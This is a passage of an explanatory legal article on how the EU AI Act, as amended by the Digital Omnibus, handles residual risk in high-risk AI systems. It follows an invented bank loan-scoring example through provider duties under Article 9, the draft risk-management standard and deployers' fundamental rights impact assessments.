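# Residual risk in high-risk AI under the EU AI Act: self-assessment and notification to market surveillance authorities

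## The AI Act's roles, categories and dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU later amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Act applies in stages. Part of it already applies, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Its duties depend on how much harm a use of AI can do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that the law bans, such as social scoring. The next covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet a long list of duties. The other two levels, limited risk and minimal risk, carry far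 fewer duties.

An AI system that a bank uses to score loan applicants is high-risk. A software company builds the system and sells it to the bank. The bank enters an applicant's data, and a loan officer sees a score. If the system was trained on past lending decisions that treated some group unfairly, it may repeat the pattern, and someone who would have repaid a loan does not get one. The software company can test for this and correct what it finds, and the bank can train its staff to question odd scores, but some wrong refusals will still happen.

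The AI Act allows a high-risk system onto the market with some remaining risk, provided that somebody has judged that risk acceptable. A software company, a bank, an independent testing organisation and a public authority could all plausibly have a say in that judgement. How much say each has, and whom they must tell, depends on the organisation's role, the system's category and the date the system first reached the market.

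### Providers and deployers

Article 3 contains the definitions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full Act as amended, with the changes marked. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except in the course of a personal, non-professional activity. In the example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

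One organisation can be both provider and deployer. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a bank that builds its own scoring system and runs it under its own name holds both roles. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU, so a company in California that sells a scoring system in the EU is a provider, and it must appoint a representative established in the EU before selling a high-risk system there.

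The provider has the heavier duties. It designs, tests and documents the system and writes the instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it behaves in use. A deployer therefore needs to know when it has become a provider, and Article 25(1) lists three ways this can happen.

The bank takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, for instance by offering the scoring tool to smaller lenders under its own brand. A contract between the bank and the software company may allocate the obligations differently. The bank also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk afterwards. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity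 assessment (the check of the system against the Act's requirements) and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Retraining the scoring model on the bank's own customers may or may not count, depending largely on whether the software company allowed for retraining in its assessment.

Finally, the bank becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. If the bank buys a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters and a manager then uses it to rank loan applicants, the bank has turned it into a credit-scoring system. Article 25 expressly covers general-purpose systems. Changing a system's purpose is probably the easiest of the three ways to become a provider by accident, because it requires no technical work.

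When a deployer becomes the provider of a system, the original company is no longer that system's provider, but it must still help the new one. The Digital Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. It also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A bank that ignores such a clause in the chatbot company's terms takes on a provider's obligations but has no claim under Article 25(2) to the information it would need to meet them. It would have to judge the residual risk of a system it did not build and cannot inspect.

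### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6 a system is high-risk either because of what people use it for or because of the product it belongs to.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only the uses named within an area count, and many AI systems in schools or police stations are therefore not high-risk. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or to establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. It therefore covers the bank's loan-scoring tool but not its tool for spotting stolen cards. It would also not cover a tool that rates only companies, since a company is not a natural person.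 Point 4(a) lists recruitment, and the European Commission gives software that sorts CVs as its everyday example.

As an exception, a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or improving the result of work a person has already completed. A provider who relies on the exception must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and must register the system in an EU database. The exception never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling, as defined in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation. Scoring an individual borrower seems to require profiling, so the bank's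 supplier should not count on the exception.

Annex I lists EU product safety laws. An AI system becomes high-risk through Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and if the law also requires an outside organisation to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI used in robot-assisted surgery, which comes under the EU's rules on medical devices. Another example is an AI component that prevents accidents in a lift, if the lift has to undergo an outside assessment.

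Since the Digital Omnibus, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Features that serve only convenience or efficiency do not qualify, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that shortens the wait in a lift lobby would normally not qualify. The Omnibus also moved machinery, previously the obvious example of an Annex I product, to Section B of the annex, which also covers cars and trains. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to Section B products. For machinery, the Commission must instead write comparable AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

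Article 6(5) gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, more than three months late, and addresses providers, deployers and supervising authorities. Even a final version will leave borderline cases open to dispute. In the part on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

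### Notified bodies, notifying authorities and notification

EU product law uses the word "notify" for two unrelated things, and the AI Act has inherited both.

A notified body is an organisation that checks certain systems before they go on sale. To become one, an organisation applies to the notifying authority of its own country, a public authority that assesses, designates and monitors such bodies. If the applicant meets the requirements, the notifying authority notifies the Commission and the other Member States, which is where the name comes from. The Commission and those states then have two weeks to object if the application included an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relied on other evidence. A notified body must be independent of the providers whose systems it checks. It may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or sell consultancy that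 would compromise its judgement.

Neither of these organisations is involved with the bank. A notifying authority deals with testing organisations and does not examine AI systems for their providers. Notified bodies do examine AI systems, but among the uses in Annex III they currently examine only biometric systems, as recital 43 of the Digital Omnibus confirms. The software company therefore checks its loan-scoring system itself.

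Notifying a market surveillance authority is a separate process that does involve the bank. It means sending information to the public authority that supervises AI systems on the market and in use. Article 27(3) requires certain deployers, including those that use credit-scoring systems, to notify the authority of the results of a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written assessment that they must make before first use. Article 26(5) requires a deployer to "inform" the authority when it has reason to think that the system presents an unacceptable risk, or has identified a serious incident. Neither article requires the authority's approval before a deployer starts using the system.

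### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply, and neither do the provider and deployer duties that depend on them. The Digital Omnibus moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Other parts of the Act kept their earlier dates. The first bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules on notified bodies since August 2025.

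The European Parliament adopted its position on the amending regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the Member States' governments, followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would otherwise have begun. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

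Parliament and Council gave their reasons for the delay in recitals 2 and 40. The technical standards meant to show providers how to meet the requirements were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Recital 2 describes the resulting compliance burden as "heavier than expected". Recital 40 adds that keeping the August 2026 date would have put the effective application of the rules at risk and raised costs by more than the date justified. These reasons concern readiness, and neither recital suggests that high-risk systems had turned out to be safer than the legislature believed in 2024. The lack of standards matters particularly for residual risk, because the Act gives no figure for what is acceptable and a provider without a standard has to work out its own criteria.

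The law firm Lewis Silkin advises organisations not to treat the extra time as a reason to delay, arguing that risk management, documentation and conformity assessment take a long time to build. The firm has an interest in giving that advice, but the amendment did leave the underlying duties largely intact.

Some systems will be exempt from the duties even after the new dates. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to those who sell and use a high-risk system that was already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Under Recital 39, the test is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market, so the exemption also covers units sold later. If the software company sells its first copy of the scoring system in November 2027, a bank that buys another copy in 2029 is still outside the Act's high-risk rules,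 as long as the design has stayed the same. The bank would have no duty under the Act to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights or to notify anyone about it. The Act's bans and data protection law would still apply.

Providers thus have a reason to put a first unit on the market before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged. It is unclear how long they can do this. A lender whose customers change, for example, will want its scoring model updated to match, and a significant design change obliges the provider to comply in full.

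This open-ended exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The Digital Omnibus did not change this date. A city that uses an old AI system to decide who qualifies for housing benefit must therefore meet the deadline, while a private bank with an equally old and unaltered scoring system has no deadline.

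## What residual risk is and what makes it acceptable

Under the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, the software company must judge whether the risk remaining in its loan-scoring system is acceptable. The Act defines risk and prescribes steps for reducing it, but does not define residual risk.

### Risk, hazard and residual risk

Under Article 3(2), risk is the probability that harm will occur combined with the severity of that harm. In the rules for high-risk systems, this means harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In banking, by contrast, credit risk is the chance that a borrower will not repay, and the bank bears the loss. A scoring system can be very good at reducing credit risk and still pose a high risk, in the Act's sense, to the people it wrongly turns down.

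The Act takes several other terms from product safety without defining them. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), which analyses the Commission's 2021 draft, borrows definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51 because the draft's risk management process closely resembles the guide's. The guide, an international document for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and residual risk as the "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". Auditors and risk managers also use the term inherent risk for the level of risk before any measures are taken.

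In the loan example, the hazard is a set of past lending decisions that treated one group unfairly. The inherent risk is the probability and severity of wrongful refusals if the software company trains its model on those decisions and does nothing else. Suppose the company removes the most suspect records, corrects the model where tests show a skew, and instructs the bank to have a loan officer review every refusal near the cut-off. The residual risk is the probability and severity of wrongful refusals that remain after these measures.

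A hazard may remain after measures to reduce the risk. Under Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on people's exposure to a hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. A loan officer's review affects the last of these but does not change the model. The accuracy of a residual risk estimate therefore depends on the assumptions about how well such measures work. If officers accept whatever the model outputs, the actual residual risk is higher than the estimate in the company's files.

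### The steps of Article 9

Article 9, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires a risk management system that covers the AI system's whole life and is regularly reviewed and updated. The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system can pose when used for its intended purpose. Schuett argues that "known" should cover whatever a provider could find out with reasonable effort, including entries in public databases of AI incidents. Otherwise, a provider could shorten its list of risks by not looking for them. For foreseeable risks, Schuett suggests that providers should search harder when the potential impact is greater. The 2021 draft said only "foreseeable", and the addition of "reasonably" in the final text confirms that providers need not search indefinitely.

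The provider must next estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A likely example is a loan officer with a long queue who treats the score as the decision. After the sale, the provider adds any risks it finds while monitoring the system in use.

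It then chooses measures, and Article 9(5) lists three kinds:

- The provider eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible".
- Where appropriate, it adds mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate.
- It gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, trains them.

Guide 51 has the same sequence for physical products: safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. It makes sense to put warnings last because they protect people only if somebody reads and acts on them. The provider must also consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have. A large bank may have statisticians who understand a note about error rates, while a small lender may not.

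Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. For the scoring system, a metric might be the difference between the rates at which the model wrongly refuses men and women, and the threshold would be the largest difference the company will tolerate, at a stated level of statistical confidence. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents the company from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results.

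The Act does not name the test metrics, and a system that passes its tests may still have an unacceptable residual risk. For example, it may treat men and women alike but fail recent immigrants because the tests did not cover them. Schuett also points to distributional shift, the tendency of AI systems to perform worse in settings that differ from their training data. A model that passed its tests on borrowers in one country may fail on borrowers in another.

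On Schuett's reading, the provider re-estimates the risk after each round of measures and adds further measures if the risk is still unacceptable. If no measures make the risk acceptable, the provider must stop developing and deploying the system. This is not explicit in Article 9, but the requirement that residual risk be acceptable can hardly mean anything else. Schuett considers two rounds the minimum, one during development and one before deployment.

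Article 9(5) requires that both the residual risk associated with each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system be judged acceptable. The overall judgement is meant to catch hazards that are minor individually but serious in combination. In a scoring system, for example, skewed training data, outdated income figures and a confusing screen may each cause few wrongful refusals, but together they may cause many, or they may all affect the same applicants. The judgement on each hazard prevents a provider from offsetting one intolerable defect against good results elsewhere.

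Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The Commission's proposal did not include this limit, which the French Presidency of the Council suggested during the negotiations. The limit relieves the software company of responsibility for matters it cannot influence, such as a bank's decision to charge refused applicants for an appeal.

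Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that can be reduced through design or information. Read literally, this means the provider need not judge a serious risk at all if nobody knows how to reduce it in those ways, which is an odd result. A more sensible reading is that Article 9(3) determines which risks the provider must work on, while the judgement on overall residual risk covers everything that is left. Article 9(5) somewhat supports this reading because it refers to the system's overall residual risk without repeating the limit. No court has decided the point, since the rules do not yet apply.

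Providers must also consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A provider that already has to run internal risk management under other EU law may combine the two processes. For AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, Article 2(13), added by the Digital Omnibus, allows the Commission to limit the application of specific requirements, including those of Article 9. It can do so where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements are affected. The test of acceptability for some products may therefore come from product law.

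### What the deployer learns about the remaining risk

A sentence in the Commission's 2021 proposal also required the provider to inform the user (the draft's term for the deployer) of the residual risks it had judged acceptable. The French Presidency suggested deleting the sentence, the Czech Presidency kept the deletion, and the final Act does not contain it.

The deployer instead receives the information listed in Article 13, mainly through the instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose and its level of accuracy, including the metrics used. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must report how the system performs for the specific groups of people on whom the deployer will use it.

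This is a lot of information, but it differs from what the 2021 draft would have required. The software company can satisfy Article 13 by writing that the model is less accurate for applicants with a short credit history. The article does not expressly require it to tell the bank how much risk it believes remains after its measures, or what criteria it used to judge that risk acceptable. The technical documentation should contain this reasoning, but under Article 11 that documentation is meant for authorities and notified bodies. A bank that wants to see the company's judgement should ask for it in the purchase contract.

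A court could narrow the gap by interpreting Article 13 broadly. Schuett read the deleted sentence and Article 13 together as a single duty to inform, and a judge might hold that a bank cannot use a system properly without knowing its main residual risks. However, the legislature's decision to leave out an explicit sentence weighs against this interpretation.

### Who judges, and by what test

Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it or by what criteria. The provider makes this judgement, because the Act makes providers responsible for meeting the requirements for high-risk systems. Scholars have disagreed about the criteria since the Act's first draft.

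Schuett again starts from Guide 51, which describes acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society". This description alone gives a software company little help, since a society has no single view on how many wrongful loan refusals are tolerable. Schuett makes it more concrete by interpreting society's values in light of the purpose of Article 9, so that they require a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers may also want to consider their own risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk they are willing to take on. Schuett concedes that nobody has settled questions such as how fair is fair enough, and concludes that providers must use their own or others' definitions until standards offer more guidance.

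The reference to risk appetite is the weakest part of this reading. A company's risk appetite is a sensible guide when the company itself would bear the losses. Under Article 9, the possible losses fall on applicants who have no part in the decision, and a company's willingness to let other people bear a risk is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) focused on how far a provider must reduce risk. The Commission's proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered this unworkable, drawing their evidence from medical devices, where EU law has long used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard for these devices because it allowed manufacturers to take costs into account. The revised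 standard required manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible, without room for economic considerations.

Manufacturers still considered costs under the stricter rule. The industry group for notified bodies reported uncertainty about how far risk had to be reduced before a product could go on sale, and some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. Although the rule looked absolute, in practice manufacturers came to be compared with one another, because they showed they had done everything possible by matching the state of the art, which in this field means something close to current good industry practice. This episode concerns a different kind of product, and the evidence for what companies did is partly trade commentary, but providers of AI systems would have much the same incentives.

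Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness, drawn from the law of negligence. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of precautions and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. For example, they note that a speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent many accidents but remove most of the benefit of driving. For AI, they would give risk more weight than burden. They point to a British test under which a company may omit a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

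Reasonableness can also lead to a stricter result. A provider may have reduced a risk as far as anyone can, and the remaining risk may still be intolerable given the system's modest benefits. The system should then not go on sale, even though the provider has done nothing wrong in designing it.

The European Parliament had proposed amendments along these lines in June 2023. The final Act adopted only some of them.

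| Point | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Experts and outside stakeholders | Not mentioned in Article 9 | Involved when relevant | Not mentioned in Article 9 |
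| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned in Article 9 | Included | Not mentioned in Article 9 |

Article 9 leaves the role of cost unclear. An expensive measure can be technically feasible, so Article 9(5) by itself seems to require it. But Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate, and Article 9(4) refers to an appropriate balance in implementing the measures. A company that skipped a cheap and effective correction to its scoring model would have no defence under any of these provisions, while one that declined to spend half its revenue on a barely measurable improvement could probably rely on Article 9(3). The text does not settle the cases in between, which include most real decisions.

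Fraser and Bello y Villarino also asked who has the standing to make such judgements. A provider has a commercial interest in resolving doubts in its own favour. They cited Google, which announced in early 2023, under competitive pressure from OpenAI, that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept. They wanted guidance from regulators and a voice for the people affected, but Article 9(5) provides for neither.

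Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. A company that supplies a bank's loan software may conclude, by its own criteria, that the product's remaining risk is acceptable. Whether a loan applicant has good reason to trust the bank's decision also depends on other things, such as whether the bank will explain a refusal and correct a mistake.

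### Whether anyone can measure the risk

A provider that has chosen a test still needs to know how large the risk is. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that each part of the definition of risk in Article 3(2) has several possible meanings, and that the choice between them can change the result.

The probability of harm depends on which event the provider counts. Suppose each use of a system has a 1 in 10,000 (0.01 per cent) chance of harming the person concerned, independently of other uses. If a bank uses the system on 10,000 people, the probability that it harms at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a provider that reports only the first can make a widely used system look safe even when it will probably harm someone.

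A provider that relies purely on observed frequencies will also put the probability of a rare harm at zero if that harm has not yet occurred in its data. This gives the provider an incentive to collect little data. Gasiola and colleagues call such choices "risk hacking". They recommend requiring estimates under more than one interpretation of probability, which would at least let a reviewer spot a convenient choice.

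Severity is even harder to measure, because harms to different rights have no common unit. The Commission stated in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with a right, without putting a price on them. Courts already make such comparisons when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case.

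The obvious way of combining the two parts is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E stands for a harmful event, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity. The formula can underrate disasters, because an extremely severe harm with a tiny probability may contribute less to the total than a common nuisance. Gasiola and colleagues therefore favour considering severity first and probability only afterwards, while also weighing the system's purpose and the burden of regulation. They find support in the Act's bans. Article 5 prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in the individual case.

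That is good evidence of how the legislature sorted AI systems into categories, but weaker evidence of how a provider should judge residual risk under Article 9(5), which covers systems the legislature already allows to be sold if the provider manages their risks. Even so, a provider that examined severity first would be less likely to overlook a grave harm to a few people.

### Whether the violation of a right can be an acceptable loss

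Some legal scholars doubt that the idea of acceptable risk fits fundamental rights at all. Gasiola and colleagues cite several who consider it contradictory to measure the value of a right. In the case of residual risk, the objection can take the following form:

1. Fundamental rights belong to individuals. An applicant's right not to suffer discrimination is that applicant's own, and other applicants cannot give it up on his or her behalf.
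2. A risk total adds up harms across many people.
3. Such a total can therefore improve while one person's position gets worse. A new version of the scoring model may wrongly refuse far fewer applicants overall, and yet refuse almost every reliable borrower from one small minority.
4. A benefit to some people does not make up for the violation of another person's right.
5. A provider that accepts a risk because the total is low may therefore have accepted a violation without noticing it.

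The argument is sound for totals, but its second step describes a way of assessing risk that the Act does not prescribe. Article 3(2) defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity and does not mention adding up harms across a population. Judging each hazard separately also gives some protection, because it stops a provider from offsetting one hazard against another. This is not enough, because the provider can still add up a single hazard's effects on everyone concerned, and that total also obscures the effects on the minority in the example.

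EU law does not support the stronger objection that a provider may never accept any risk to a fundamental right. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on most rights if they are provided for by law and respect the essence of the right. The limits must also be necessary and proportionate, and must genuinely serve an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others. An interference with one of these rights is a violation only if it fails this test. A few guarantees, such as the ban on torture, permit no limits.

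Applying the test to the scoring system raises questions that a risk total doesn't cover. Careful lending is a legitimate aim because it protects the bank's depositors and keeps borrowers out of debts they cannot repay. The bank also has the freedom to conduct business under Article 16 of the Charter. But the company would have to show that the burden on the minority is necessary. If another model predicts repayment equally well and treats the group fairly, the company cannot justify the original, however good its risk total. If a fairer model would be less accurate, the company must consider whether the extra accuracy justifies the burden on these particular people. No benefit can justify a use that violates the essence of a right.

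Proportionality can therefore reconcile acceptable risk with fundamental rights. It incorporates much of the objection that the two are irreconcilable, because a provider has to examine how harm is distributed and justify that harm to the people who bear it.

The test leaves much undecided when a software company applies it. Courts developed it mainly to review laws and official decisions, and under Article 51 the Charter applies to EU institutions and to Member States when they implement EU law, not to companies. A company cannot itself supply the legal basis that Article 52(1) requires, and the AI Act, which allows high-risk systems in general, does not authorise any particular pattern of refusals. The company can use the test's reasoning, but it is then assessing its own product before any judge has considered the case.

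Mistakes are a more basic difficulty. To be proportionate, an interference must serve a legitimate aim, and a wrongful refusal serves none, because the bank loses a good customer and the applicant loses the loan. The company can instead try to justify using a system that is known to make some mistakes. The test doesn't specify how many mistakes are too many or how unevenly they may be distributed.

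Court awards do not provide the figure either. In *Bindl v Commission*, EU judges ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. Judges can evidently put an amount on an injury to a right after it happens, but that does not mean a company may cause such injuries as long as it can afford the compensation.

### The draft European standard

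Standards were supposed to give providers more definite criteria. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are preparing a standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a published standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, and the standard then confers a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows it can expect authorities to treat the matching requirements as met unless there is evidence to the contrary.

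As of December 2026, prEN 18228 is still a draft. The committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies and others comment, began on 7 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the draft, gives 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date. DIN, the German standards institute, took comments on a German and English version until 11 November, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026).

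The remaining steps may be quick. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the organisations can publish without a formal vote if the enquiry is positive. They would deal with the comments in the next version, so an objection to the rules on acceptability might not affect the first edition, which providers will use when the duties begin.

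CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and it gained harmonised status on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At the same pace, a risk management standard published in March 2027 would have legal effect by the summer, some months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. A negative enquiry or a critical review by the Commission would use up those months.

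The scope of CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) states that providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its contents list includes a management policy on how to set the criteria, a process for setting and updating them for individual residual risks, and a separate process for the overall residual risk. Later clauses cover the evaluation of both kinds of risk. An annex covers objective evidence for the criteria, and the draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something.

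A company that follows such a standard will have to write down its criteria and how it arrived at them. This would make it harder to decide first and find reasons later, which improves on a duty only to judge whether the risk is acceptable. But two companies could sell similar scoring systems, set different limits on wrongful refusals, and both conform. The draft also directs providers to consider the state of the art when they decide whether a system is suitable for the market, and defines the term as what is generally accepted as good practice in technology. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned against this dependence on industry practice three years earlier.

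The draft addresses the difference between rights and physical safety in Annex C. According to the contents list in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the annex covers who is legally obliged to respect fundamental rights, the scope and strength of a right's protection, and how to assess the extent of an interference. The proportionality test raises similar questions. However, the annex is "informative", which means that it offers guidance but adds no requirements, so a provider could apparently conform to the standard without following the annex's advice on rights.

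Much therefore depends on who writes the standard and whether outsiders can follow their work. Fraser and Bello y Villarino observed that standards bodies consist largely of industry insiders, have little experience with human rights and make little room for civil society. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

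## How a deployer decides whether to go ahead

The software company judges whether the residual risk of its loan-scoring system is acceptable in a product that many lenders may buy, while the bank has to decide whether to use the system with its own applicants and staff. The AI Act requires the bank to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use, but largely leaves it to the bank to decide whether to go ahead afterwards.

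### Why the provider's judgement does not settle the matter

The same model can do more harm at one bank than at another because different people apply. Suppose it wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants in group A and 6 per cent in group B, meaning that it turns down people who would have repaid. (All figures for the loan example, here and below, are invented.) If group B made up 2 per cent of the people in the software company's tests, the overall rate of wrongful refusals in those tests was 2.08 per cent. The rate is 2.4 per cent at a bank where group B makes up a tenth of applicants, and 4 per cent at a branch where it makes up half. A company with a limit of 3 per cent could therefore have honestly passed a system that exceeds the limit at that branch from the first day of use.

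The number of applications also matters. If 2.4 per cent of applicants are wrongly refused, a bank with 40,000 applications a year wrongly refuses 960 people, and a small lender with 400 wrongly refuses about 10. The bank does more harm in total, but the small lender may find it harder to notice a problem. Only 40 of its applicants belong to group B, and it wrongly refuses two or three of them, which is too few to distinguish a pattern from chance.

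The supplier also has to guess how the bank's staff will behave. It may have assumed that a trained officer spends 15 minutes on each application near the cut-off, while the bank allows only three. But a bank with a quick appeal procedure may correct mistakes that would be final elsewhere.

The data a system can access also varies between organisations. Kumar wrote in *The FRIA is coming* (October 2026) that privacy and security teams can usually describe an AI model and its vendor, but are often much less certain what the system can access once they connect it to their own data. A scoring product with a chat assistant for loan officers might be able to search customers' emails at one bank but not at another. The supplier cannot assess permissions that the bank has not yet granted.

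In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025) point out that a deployer may have had no part in designing the system it must assess. They recommend that provider and deployer discuss the risks where they can. Article 27(2) allows the bank to rely on an impact assessment the provider has already made, but only "in similar cases". A test on a national sample is a poor match for a branch with very different customers.

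### The six contents of a FRIA

Article 27(1), which the Commission publishes on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page, lists what the assessment must contain:

- (a) A description of the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose. The bank might write that the system scores online applications for personal loans and that an officer makes the decision. If it also wants to use the score to set interest rates, it should first check whether the supplier intended that.
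- (b) The period and frequency of use. MediaLaws' *Pre-deployment Questionnaire* (2025), which accompanies the method of Cosentini and colleagues, includes questions about the start date, the end date and the exact number of uses per day, week or month. With a count, the bank can turn an error rate into a number of people.
- (c) The categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect in the specific context. For a loan these include people who never apply, such as a partner who would have lived in the house.
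- (d) The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information the provider supplies under Article 13. The bank would enter wrongful refusals here, and the difference between groups A and B.
- (e) A description of how the deployer implements human oversight, according to the instructions for use.
- (f) The measures the deployer will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms. The bank might promise a fresh decision by a second officer within ten days.

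Item (d) is the hardest to complete, because the provider need not pass on its own estimate of residual risk. Item (e) is easy to complete badly, because a bank can describe its review procedure accurately without ever having checked whether officers overrule the model. Item (f) concerns what happens after something has gone wrong. Apart from human oversight, none of the six items expressly requires measures to prevent harm. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to underline that the primary purpose of a FRIA is to prevent violations, which the list does not make obvious.

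Article 27 sets no maximum level of risk above which a deployer may not use a system. It does not use the word "acceptable", on which the provider's duty in Article 9(5) depends. Nor does it require the deployer to compare the system with alternatives, weigh its benefits against its harms, or refrain from using it if the assessment turns out badly. A bank could truthfully report that the system wrongly refuses applicants from one group at three times the rate of another, describe its complaints procedure and start using the system. This would satisfy Article 27, but it might still break discrimination law or oblige the bank to suspend the system under other provisions of the AI Act.

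A single threshold for acceptable risk would arguably be arbitrary, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains 50 rights and freedoms and Annex III covers uses from exam marking to border control. But because the Act sets none, a deployer has to choose its own test, and a fundamental rights impact assessment that describes the risks well can be complete even if it weighs them poorly.

### The Commission's draft template

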